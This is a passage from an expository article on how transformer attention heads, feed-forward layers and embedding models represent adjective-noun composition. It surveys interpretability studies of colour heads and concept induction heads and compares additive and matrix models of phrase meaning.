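Springer, Kotha and colleagues demonstrated this limit and a simple way around it in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024). In "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", the vectors for the first three words are the same, although the sentences express different attitudes. They gave the model each sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole of the first. To test whether the vectors for early words now included later information, they built sentences with the same beginning and either a paraphrased or an unrelated ending, then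 compared only the vectors for the beginning. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors from the second copy were typically closer when the endings meant the same thing than when they were unrelated. In the same way, the vector for the second "creature" in "the creature is blue, the creature is blue" could include the creature's colour.

One repetition makes every token of the sentence available, but *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that each further repetition improved performance on tasks that label individual tokens. Earlier work on whole sentences had found no gain after the first repetition.

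Some transformers have no such limit. The original transformer was built for translation, and the half that processed the source sentence had no mask, so "créature" could attend to "bleue" directly.

When the adjective comes first, the mask stops it from attending to the noun, so at each layer "blue" has the same hidden state in "a blue car" as in "a blue creature". A head's W_OV therefore maps it to the same vector in both phrases. The noun can change the attention weight, which scales that vector, but it can't change the vector's direction. With several heads, the same adjective can add different directions to different nouns, for example if "hair" makes one head attend to "red" and "wine" makes another do so.

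### Shared weights, rescaling and non-linear layers

Attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. In "a fluffy blue creature", let "fluffy" be (0, 0, 1, 0), an adjective with no blueness component. Both adjectives score 4 and each gets a weight of 0.49, so the head adds 0.98 units of blueness instead of the 1.93 it adds without "fluffy". The noun's projection onto the blueness direction falls by about half, even though being fluffy doesn't make the creature less blue. Repeating "blue" has little effect because the head takes a weighted average instead of a sum, so "a blue blue creature" gets only 1.96 units.

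Long texts cause a similar loss. If 100 other tokens with a score of 0 come before "a blue creature", the weight on "blue" falls to 0.35, even though each of those tokens gets less than 1% of the weight. Doubling the query would restore it to 0.97. A head therefore needs large gaps between its scores to work in long texts.

Vaswani and colleagues give this averaging as a reason for having several heads. One head could attend only to colours and another only to textures, so that "blue" and "fluffy" would no longer share one head's attention. A single head could also handle both words, adding blueness for "blue" and furriness for "fluffy", each at about half strength. Beckmann and Queloz expect heads to perform several operations at once, since each head's matrices act on vectors that encode many features. It is therefore risky to label a head an "adjective head" after seeing it do one thing.

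The model also rescales each vector before each layer, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers. Before the head acts, "creature" is (1, 0, 0, 0), which becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) after rescaling. Afterwards it is (1, 0, 0, 1.93), which becomes about (0.92, 0, 0, 1.78). The next layer therefore receives a noun coordinate less than half as large, although the head added nothing to that coordinate. This effect is much smaller in real models, where one addition is usually a small part of a vector with thousands of numbers.

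Elhage and colleagues show that the older layer norm is a fixed linear step plus a constant, apart from its division by the standard deviation. They therefore treat that division as a multiplier that varies from one position to the next. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the running sum in the residual stream after each addition. Most current models rescale only the copy that a layer reads, which leaves the running sum unchanged.

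Feed-forward layers change the picture more, because they can respond to combinations. In Vaswani and colleagues' version, with the vectors written as columns, such a layer computes

FFN(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁ x + b₁) + b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants and the maximum applies to each number separately. Suppose that one of these numbers is max(0, x₁ + x₄ − 2), where x₁ is the noun coordinate and x₄ is blueness. It is 0 for a plain creature and 0.93 for "a blue creature", at 1 + 1.93 − 2. For "a fluffy blue creature" it is 0 again, because 1 + 0.98 falls just short of 2. W₂ can turn this number into a vector in any direction, for example one for imaginary animals. The word "blue" then changes "creature" in a second direction, and halving the blueness removes that second change completely.

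Elhage and colleagues can treat a head as linear by holding its attention weights fixed, but they have no similar method for feed-forward layers. The vector a head adds at "creature" is therefore only the first part of the change "blue" makes there. Later layers can process it differently for different nouns, even when the head adds the same vector to each.

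## What trained attention heads have been found to add

The head in the four-coordinate example was designed to turn "creature" blue. Trained heads have no such tidy layout, so researchers have to work out what each one adds. They can analyse the head's value-output matrix, or run the model on many inputs and record the vectors the head adds. Both methods give them vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which they still have to translate into something like "blue".

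### Colour heads in an image model

The translation is easiest in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare a vector from inside the image encoder with the vector for a phrase. The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus an extra one called the class token. The final vector at the class token becomes CLIP's summary of the whole image.

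Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the shared space to label whole attention heads. They first measured how much each part of the encoder contributes directly to the summary by replacing its contribution with its average over many images. Doing this to all the feed-forward layers at once lowered image classification accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and doing it to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. That left 64 heads to explain in ViT-L/14, a version of the encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads.

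Gandelsman and colleagues recorded the output of each of these heads on many images. They then searched 3,498 descriptions generated with ChatGPT for the one whose direction accounted for the most variation in that output, removed that direction, and searched again, up to 60 times. The top descriptions for one head in layer 22 included "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color". Those for a head in layer 21 included descriptions of images with blue, purple, pink and orange colours. When they kept only the part of each head's output that lay along the directions of its 60 descriptions and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%.

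Many heads had no such theme. The top five descriptions for one head in layer 20 were about wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. The pool may have lacked a fitting description, or the head may have a clear role only in combination with others.

A label for a whole head also doesn't tell us which of its directions stands for which colour. Gentile and colleagues, in *From Weights to Concepts*, label the directions one by one. They use singular value decomposition to split each head's value-output matrix into pairs of read and write directions. ViT-L/14 has 64 pairs per head, or 4,096 in the last four layers. They describe each direction as follows:

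1. Carry the direction into the space that images and text share, and subtract the average image vector.
2. Find the closest match among 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of concepts.
3. Add another concept, chosen both for how well it fits the part of the direction that is still unexplained and for how similar it is to the concepts already on the list.
4. Refit the weights of all the chosen concepts, none of which may be negative, and repeat until the list has five.

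The similarity requirement in the third step is a compromise. Without it, the lists fitted the directions better but often made little sense. Taking the five closest concepts instead gave sensible lists that fitted the directions poorly.

In head 8 of layer 23, the last layer, all five of the strongest pairs are about colour.

| Pair | Colour it reads | Colour it writes | Top concept for the written direction |
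|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red | "pink red" |
| 2 | orange | purple | "royal purple" |
| 3 | yellow | blue | "blue pink" |
| 4 | light green | orange | "cobalt ocher" |
| 5 | brown | yellow-blue | "nashville warbler" |

Gentile and colleagues found similar colour heads in a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, and in ViT-L/14 they also found heads for materials, letters and places. So training produces heads whose weights read some colour directions and write others.

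The table is puzzling, though, because a head that copied colours from the patches to the summary would read and write the same colour. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels. Each pair also applies to negative amounts, so a patch with a negative amount of "yellow" adds a negative amount of "blue". But the concept weights can't be negative, so the labels describe only one end of each line. The labels for the directions the head reads are also somewhat less accurate, probably because those directions are further from the final space, where the text vectors lie. The weights are therefore better evidence that the head processes colours than of what it does with any particular colour.

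Gentile and colleagues checked their labels by rebuilding each direction from its concepts. Even 50 concepts weren't enough to rebuild every direction perfectly. But when they replaced the last layer's directions with the rebuilt versions, accuracy on four image classification tests hardly changed, so whatever the concepts leave out seems to matter little for image classification. They also retrieved the images closest to each direction from a collection of about 12 million and had a language model rate how well the images matched the label, and the match was best in the last layer.

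Editing the model is a stronger test because it shows whether the model uses a direction. The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land, and CLIP often classifies the bird by the background. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how closely the label of each singular vector pair related to backgrounds or locations, then set the singular values of the related pairs to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of random pairs lowered it to 45.1%.

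It is less clear that editing single directions beats removing whole heads. In their comparison, setting the output of whole location heads to zero gave 68.0%, but Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% by replacing the output of such heads with its average.

These heads add to a vector that stands for the whole image, whereas the head in the "a blue creature" example has to add blueness to the vector of one particular noun. The image vector belongs to the class token, and in the last layer only what a head adds there can reach CLIP's output. If a photograph shows a blue bird on a red car, a colour head adds both colours to that single vector.

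### Heads that promote colour words

Models that generate text have no separate text encoder to supply labels, so Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, used the output vectors of the unembedding as a dictionary. They recorded a head's output on many prompts and looked for a small set of these vectors that together explained as much of it as possible. For one head in layer 25 of Mistral-7B, the first five tokens selected were all months. For another, in layer 24, they were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English".

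To find the heads most relevant to a topic, researchers restricted the dictionary to words on that topic and ranked all the heads by how much of their output those words could explain. They then flipped the sign of the top heads' outputs, so a head that had added h to the hidden state now added −h. This is a harsher test than removing the head, because it changes the hidden state by −2h instead of −h.

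Basile and colleagues tried this on trivia questions, just over 6% of which had a country as the answer. Flipping 8 heads, 0.8% of Mistral-7B's total, clearly hurt its answers to the country questions, while its other answers got worse more gradually. Some effect on the other answers is expected, since a question can involve a country without having one as its answer. Flipping random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Flipping heads picked with the logit lens, by the average score they gave to country names, hurt both kinds of answer equally.

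The colour experiment used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model built on Mistral-7B that also accepts images. The model wrote one-sentence captions for photographs while Basile and colleagues either flipped the top colour heads or multiplied their output by 5. The table shows the average number of colour words per caption as a multiple of the unmodified model's average. The figures for randomly chosen heads are medians over ten sets.

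| Heads changed | Colour heads flipped | Random heads flipped | Colour heads × 5 | Random heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 2.44 | 0.96 |

Flipping 16 heads removed the word "pink" from the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" and changed nothing else. Amplifying the same heads changed the caption to "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater." In every case, a standard score of the captions' similarity to those written by people stayed at 80% or more of its original value.

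Results for a larger LLaVA model were similar, but those for Gemma3-12B, which has fewer heads, were less consistent. Flipping its top 8 colour heads cut colour words to 0.33 times the normal number. Flipping the top 32 left them at 1.06 times the normal number, while the similarity score fell to 68%. Flipping 32 random heads also removed most of the colour words, but the score fell to 25%, so those captions had probably broken down.

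These results show that a few heads strongly influence whether a model mentions colours, but not that those heads mark things as coloured. A head that writes along the output vector for "blue" raises the score of "blue" as the next word. This helps prediction after "a small dachshund wearing a", but not at "creature" in "a blue creature", where the next word is more likely to be "flew". An attribute direction at the noun could be quite different from the output vector for the colour word, so a dictionary of output vectors might miss it.

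Basile and colleagues changed each head at every position at once, so their edits also don't show whether the heads marked the image patches as pink or promoted the word "pink" when the caption reached the sweater. They suggest changing heads only at chosen positions as future work.

In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, Arnold and Gröbner (2025) found a head that affects whether a model names an attribute at all. They gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 prompts such as one stating that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, followed by "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". Over 100 prompts of this kind, the model continued with the tool 75% of the time and with the attribute of the object 4% of the time. Multiplying the value vector of a single head in the first layer by a negative number changed these rates to 33% and 36%. Answers that were neither of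 the two expected words increased from 21% to 31%. This experiment also measures which word comes next, so it doesn't show whether the head changes the vector at "beam".

### Directions that concept heads read

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that analogies in Llama-2-7b work much better after hidden states go through a transformation built from attention heads. If attributes have their own directions, one might expect analogies to work well without the transformation.

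Induction heads copy things from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the current token is "Harry", an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and copies it as the prediction. Feucht and others had previously distinguished token induction heads, which copy the exact token, from concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning. A concept induction head has to pick out the meaning from a hidden state that also encodes spelling, capital letters and much else, so its value-output matrix should work as a filter for meaning.

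Feucht and colleagues added up the value-output matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads to get a single matrix, L. They gave the model each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state at the end. Then they computed

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest of the transformed words was "Beijing". It was the right word 80% of the time with L and 47% of the time with the raw hidden states. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when it answered such questions after seeing five examples.

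These scores aren't comparable with those from word2vec. The candidates were only the words in the same task, which makes the test easier than choosing from a full vocabulary. But the question's own words seem to have stayed among the candidates, since many of the wrong answers were words from the question. Linzen's results on word2vec showed that this makes the test harder.

A toy example shows how a matrix like L can help. Suppose that the first two coordinates encode meaning and the third encodes spelling:

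- Greece = (1, 0, 2)
- Athens = (1, 1, −2)
- China = (3, 0, 1)
- Beijing = (3, 1, 3)

Athens − Greece + China is (3, 1, −3). The nearest word is "Athens", at a distance of 2.2, and "Beijing" is 6 away. If L deletes the third coordinate, the result is (3, 1), which is exactly "Beijing". The original embeddings already contained the step from country to capital, but it was obscured by differences in spelling.

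The same reasoning applies to the real matrix. L is linear, so it transforms a step between two words the same way wherever the step starts. It can't turn two unrelated steps into matching ones except by shrinking the parts in which they differ. The capital direction must therefore already exist in the hidden states, mixed with a lot of other information. This could partly explain why Liu and colleagues found only weak signs of parallelograms in raw hidden states.

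The useful part of the space is also fairly small. One head in Llama-2-7b can write in at most 128 dimensions, but 80 heads together can cover all 4,096, and Feucht and colleagues found that their combined matrix L does. When they kept only L's 256 largest singular values, a sixteenth of the total, and set the rest to zero, the analogies they had selected worked as well as before.

A similar matrix built from token induction heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token matrix, perhaps because a verb ending has more to do with grammar than with meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix beat the sum over all the heads in the model. Opposites necessarily failed, because a single direction for "opposite" would require possible − impossible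 to equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have the same vector.

L sums heads from different layers and applies them all to the same hidden state, so it is a measuring tool rather than a step in the model's computation. The results show which directions these heads can read and copy, but not that a head adds one word's attribute to another word.

### Signals from one head to another

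A head's addition usually affects the model's output only if a later component uses it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced such a signal in GPT-2 small, an early model with 768 numbers per hidden state, from where it is added to where it is used. They used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that a "mover" head in layer 9 copies one of the names, and that four "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 make the mover head attend less to the repeated name.

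To see from the weights alone whether one head writes what another reads, one can multiply their matrices:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score is high when the second matrix responds to the directions that the first one writes. On whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split each inhibition head's value-output matrix into its 64 singular terms and scored each one separately. In one head, a single term scored five standard deviations above the average.

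Removing only the best-scoring term generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along the term's write direction and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of which name was correct.

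This is good evidence that a head can write along a single direction and that a later head can respond to how far the vector extends along it. A similar two-dimensional signal passes from a head that detects repeated names to the inhibition heads. But the search failed in a third case, where one head's output is supposed to change another head's keys. The best-understood signal encodes only a name's position, "first name" or "second name", and nothing about the person.

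When a word is split into several pieces, the model has to combine them before it can treat them as one word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that three heads in layer 1 carry information from the first piece and write a vector that points slightly towards the embedding of the whole word. Together, these heads account for 39% of the effect under study, while all the attention in that layer accounts for 53%. The effect depends almost entirely on the value vectors, which hold the content that the heads move. Replacing the queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference.

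The average cosine between the three heads' output and the word's own embedding is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Unrelated vectors with a few thousand dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the alignment is real but very weak. Even so, the amount the heads write in that direction predicts moderately well whether the model puts the word together, with a rank correlation of 0.52. A head's output can apparently be useful even when it is only weakly aligned with the relevant direction.

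### From an adjective to its noun

No study seems to have followed an adjective's meaning all the way through a text model. Such a study would have to show that a head at the noun attends to the adjective, that the head's value-output matrix turns the adjective's vector into an attribute direction, and that later layers use the result. Existing studies show these steps separately, in different models and for different kinds of information.

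The closest study is *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), which used ambiguous nouns in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses of each noun were, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for the same sense. Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors in the Pythia models, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, and tested how well the distances predicted the ratings. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 52% for one with 410 million. The word before the noun therefore changes the noun's vector in a way that partly matches the noun's meaning.

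They then looked for heads that might cause this change. In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 directed an average of 76% of the noun's attention to the modifier. Its attention to modifiers grew during training at about the same time as the distances began to match the ratings. Removing the heads they identified made the noun vectors worse at separating the senses, especially in the smallest model.

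Because the modifier always came directly before the noun, a head could pass this test by attending to the previous token, whatever it was. So they also tried sentences with "kind of" between the two words, and others where the clue was a verb. The smallest model's heads did poorly on these sentences, but several heads in the larger model still attended to the informative word.

These results cover the attention from noun to modifier and its effect on the noun's vector, but not the direction in which the vector moves. We can't tell from the distance between "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" whether "marinated" moved "lamb" towards food, or whether it would move "tofu" the same way. Choosing between two senses of a word may also be a different process from adding a property such as blueness to a word with only one sense.

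Two other projects concentrate on why a head attends where it does. Suppose that the hidden state at the noun is a sum of feature directions f with amounts a, and the one at the adjective is a sum of directions g with amounts b. Before the division by √d, the attention score then splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ a_f b_g (fᵀ W_QK g)

In the four-coordinate head, the pair "noun" and "adjective" contributes 4 to the score and every other pair contributes 0. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses interactions of this kind to explain attention patterns in models at Anthropic. It adds the results to attribution graphs, diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another and the output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026)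 looks for small subspaces in which the query and key match on particular features, including categories of meaning.

Either method could help explain why "creature" attends to "blue". But the pair scores depend only on W_QK, so they don't show what the head then adds to the noun.

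## Whether an adjective adds the same vector to every noun

If blueness is a fixed direction, the word "blue" should add the same vector to "car" as to "creature". This is plausible for "blue", since a blue car and a blue creature have roughly the same colour, but less plausible for "red", because red wine is nearly purple and red hair is closer to orange. Before transformers existed, researchers studying this problem proposed two simple rules for computing a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. One rule adds a vector for the adjective to the noun's vector. The other multiplies the noun's vector by a matrix that represents the adjective.

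### Adding a vector or applying a matrix

Let u be the adjective's vector, v the noun's vector and p the vector for the whole phrase. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, start from the general form

p = Au + Bv

where A and B are matrices that stay the same for all words. If both are the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is simple addition:

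p = u + v

The adjective's contribution is u in simple addition and Au in the general form. Neither depends on the noun, so both rules are consistent with each adjective having a fixed direction. An attention head that attends only to the adjective also follows the general form, with its value-output matrix as A and the identity matrix as B.

Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, instead give each adjective its own matrix:

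p = B_adj v

Here "red" is a function rather than a vector. It takes the vector for "wine" and returns the vector for "red wine". It changes a noun's vector v by B_adj v − v, which can be different for every noun.

Baroni and Zamparelli use matrices for a linguistic reason. A phrase with an intersective adjective refers to things that belong to two sets, as "blue cars" refers to things that are both blue and cars. "Small" is not intersective, since a small elephant is an elephant but not a small animal. Privative adjectives such as "fake" are harder still to treat as intersective, because a fake gun is not a gun. Even the meaning of a colour adjective can depend on the noun. Baroni and Zamparelli point out that a red Ferrari is red on the outside and a red watermelon on the inside, and Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, note that red wine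 is not a standard red.

| Phrase | Adding a fixed vector | Applying a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| blue car | Moves "car" by the same step as "creature" | Can make the same step, using a component that all nouns share |
| red wine, red hair | Moves both towards the same red | Can move drinks towards purple and hair towards orange |
| small elephant | Makes the same step down in size as for any noun | Can make a larger step for larger things |
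| fake gun | Adds fakeness and keeps everything "gun" encodes | Can delete whatever encodes that guns fire |

Adding the same vector for "small" to every noun could work even for "small elephant." If the size direction measures the logarithm of an animal's weight, a fixed step along it could halve the weight of any animal, whether an elephant or a mouse. Half an elephant's weight is still far more than most animals weigh, so the sum would represent something small for an elephant but large for an animal.

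"Fake" is harder to represent as one vector added to every noun. Suppose that four coordinates stand for being shaped like a gun, being shaped like a flower, firing bullets and being alive. "Gun" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "flower" is (0, 1, 0, 1). "Fake gun" should be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "fake flower" should be (0, 1, 0, 0). "Fake" would therefore have to add (0, 0, −1, 0) to "gun" but (0, 0, 0, −1) to "flower", so no single vector works for both. A matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and multiplies the last two by zero gives the correct vector for each phrase.

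Addition can account for some phrases that look like counterexamples to it. Most people consider a goldfish neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, but a very typical pet fish. Coecke and Lewis reproduce this with invented vectors for six attributes, such as being scaly or living in a house. They turn "pet" into an adjective by adding up the vectors for some pets, then multiply each number in the result by the corresponding number in the vector for "fish". This is the same as applying a matrix with the adjective's numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cosine of "goldfish" is 0.73 with "pet", 0.60 with "fish" and 0.94 with "pet fish". But adding their vectors for "pet" and "fish" gives a vector whose cosine with "goldfish" is 0.81, which is also higher than for either word alone.

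### Tests on word counts

Mitchell and Lapata tested several rules for combining the vectors of subjects and verbs, and left adjectives for later work. "Glowed" means something like "burned" in "the fire glowed", but is closer to "beamed" in "the face glowed". They asked 49 people to rate the similarity of such sentences, and compared the ratings with cosines between vectors built from word counts. Adding the vectors gave good and bad matches the same average cosine, 0.59. Multiplying them number by number gave 0.42 for good matches and 0.28 for bad ones. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.17 for multiplication and 0.04 for addition, while people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.40. Mitchell and Lapata argue that a sum lumps the two words' contents together, whereas a product selects the content of one word that is relevant to the other.

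Baroni and Zamparelli, by contrast, found that learning a matrix for each adjective predicted phrase vectors better than adding the adjective's vector to the noun's. They treated each of 26,440 phrases, such as "young husband", as a single word and built its vector from the words that occur near it. To predict a phrase's vector, they learned a matrix for its adjective, one of 36, from that adjective's other phrases and applied it to the noun's vector. They then ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their cosine with the prediction. The correct phrase had a median rank of 170 with the matrices, 257 with addition and 448 with the noun's vector alone. When they multiplied the two vectors instead, the median rank was outside the top 1,000.

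This is evidence that matrices predict phrases better than adding the adjective's own vector, but it's weaker evidence that the adjective's effect depends on the noun. Each matrix has 90,000 numbers fitted to phrases with that adjective, while addition has no fitted numbers. The vector for "red" also encodes how the word is used outside such phrases. A fairer comparison would have included a single vector for each adjective, fitted to its phrases and added to every noun.

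The correct phrase was also outside the top 1,000 for 27% of the matrices' predictions. Many of these phrases were rare or odd, such as "white profile", so their counted vectors may be unreliable. None of the 36 adjectives was privative. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that most vector studies of adjectives and nouns do not discuss privative adjectives, although addition should do worst on them.

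### Tests on embeddings from transformers

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, repeated the comparison with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, along with BERT. Their main dataset had 8,956 compound words such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They tested six rules for predicting a compound's embedding from the embeddings of its two parts, and measured the cosine between the predicted and true embeddings. The table shows the average cosine for each rule, where u is the embedding of the first part and v is the embedding of the second.

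| Rule | Prediction | Three modern models | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | u + v | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.773 | 0.891 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | uᵢvᵢ for each number | −0.026 | −0.610 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv, with fitted matrices | 0.868 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | two hidden layers | 0.797 | 0.932 |

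Dilation stretches one vector towards the other, but its prediction is still a weighted sum of u and v, so it makes sense that the first three rules score almost the same. Multiplication probably fails because these embeddings contain negative numbers. Where both words have a negative component, the product is positive, so the predicted vector can point away from both words. Mitchell and Lapata built their vectors from ratios of probabilities, which are never negative, so they didn't have this problem.

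Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, beats simple addition by about 0.1. It uses one pair of matrices for all the words, so the first part of a compound contributes Au whatever the second part is. The improvement therefore suggests that the best vector to add isn't the word's own embedding, but it is no evidence against a fixed contribution. The neural network could have made the first part's effect depend on the second, but it did worse than ridge regression on all three modern models. A larger network might have done better, because this one's last hidden layer had only 128 numbers, which confines its predictions to a small part of a space with 768 to 3,072 dimensions.

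Nagar and colleagues then crossed 25 adjectives of colour, material, size and shape with 25 nouns to get 625 phrases, including unlikely ones such as "magenta watermelon". The average cosine for simple addition was 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI. In the Google and Mistral models, "red" plus "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word was, and almost as close as "red-colored ball". But the researchers chose these phrases because their meanings are transparent, so the set leaves out nouns such as "wine" and "hair" and adjectives such as "fake".

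They also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough". Addition worked about as well on these as on real compounds, with cosines of 0.862 and 0.854 in the Mistral model. They take this as a sign that the additive structure comes from the models' architecture and not from training. The result suggests that addition can work on compounds a model has never seen, but the model could still have learned a general rule from other compounds during training.

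### Why a high cosine can mislead

With simple addition, the average cosine between the predicted and true embeddings of compounds is 0.891 in BERT, higher than in any of the three modern models. Nagar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT fits the rule worst, because unrelated compounds also have high cosines in BERT. They compared these cosines with those for 1,000 random pairs, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical, was 0.289 for BERT and between 0.819 and 0.829 for the modern models.

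Unrelated texts have high cosines when all the vectors share a large common part. Suppose "blue" is (10, 1, 0), "car" is (10, 0, 1) and "blue car" is (10, −1, −1). The sum of the two words is (20, 1, 1). Its last two numbers, which distinguish this phrase from others, have the wrong sign. Its cosine with the true vector is still 0.98, because the first number is much larger than the others in both vectors.

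Ridge regression's divergence scores on the modern models, 0.829 to 0.831, are hardly higher than addition's, although its cosines are clearly higher. The divergence may have reached its ceiling, since a common software function reports its square root, computed with natural logarithms, which can't exceed 0.833. Random pairs are also an easy baseline, because a prediction for "blue car" could beat them by getting only the car right. A stricter baseline would keep the noun and change the adjective.

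In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method on sentences labelled with concepts such as a film's genre or location. They fitted one vector to each of 47 concepts, so that the sum of a sentence's concept vectors would approximate its embedding. They then predicted the average embedding for a combination of concepts left out of the fitting, and repeated the test with shuffled labels. For Llama-2-7B, the average cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.936 with the real labels and 0.815 with the shuffled ones. For an untrained BERT, the figures were 0.9884 and 0.9882, so its almost perfect cosine was not evidence that concept vectors add up to the embedding.

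Comparing results with a shuffled-label baseline can reverse a conclusion. In a small sentence-embedding model, the cosine fell from 0.941 in the second-to-last layer to 0.776 in the last, which Guo and colleagues describe as a drop in additive structure. But the cosine for shuffled labels fell further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the advantage of the real labels grew from 0.114 to 0.290. In a separate test, the share of cases where the correct embedding was among the five closest to the prediction fell only from 62% to 59%.

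This second test has a weakness too. Untrained BERT passed it 44% of the time, close to the 48% it reached after training. An untrained network still gives each word its own random vector, and sentences about the same concepts tend to share words. Shared vocabulary could therefore produce some additive structure before the network has learned anything about meaning.

None of these embeddings is the hidden state of a noun. Guo and colleagues computed their Llama embeddings by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens. If "blue" had no effect on the hidden state of "car", the average for "blue car" would be (u + v)/2, which has a cosine of exactly 1 with u + v. A phrase embedding can therefore look perfectly additive even if the adjective never changes the noun's hidden state. A direct test would compare the noun's hidden state with and without the adjective, and check whether "blue" makes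 the same difference to "car" as to "creature".

### What models infer from an adjective and a noun

Another approach is to ask models what follows from a phrase. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked whether an object described by an adjective and a noun is still an example of the noun. People's answers depend on both words. They usually consider a fake watch a watch, but a counterfeit dollar bill never counts as a dollar bill. Context also matters, since a fake crowd might count as a crowd if it consists of paid actors but not if it consists of painted dummies.

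Ross and colleagues gave models 28 such phrases, each with one context that supports "yes" and one that supports "no". Three of the larger models, including Llama 3 70B, did about as well as people. Most models did as well on phrases that never occur in a large collection of web text as on common ones, so they were probably not recalling memorised answers. Because the answer changes while the adjective and noun stay the same, a fixed vector or matrix for "fake" can't explain this result by itself. The model must also use the context, but we can't tell from its answers where in the network this happens.

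Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers with their hidden states on three tasks:

- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence still holds without its adjective. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record. If the police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief.
- **PLANE** includes inferences to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
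- **CompComb** has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to choose which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

The twelve models tested were fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Their answers were erratic, with scores ranging from 13 to 78 out of 100 on AddOne, 33 to 43 on PLANE and 45 to 96 on CompComb. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often did worse than the basic versions.

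Some of the models seem to have hardly done the task. Five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. On the measure that Dhar and colleagues used, a model that gave the same answer to every question would get this score if "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Three models shared the top AddOne score of 78.49. A model could get that score by always giving the same answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time, so even the best AddOne scores may involve no reasoning about adjectives.

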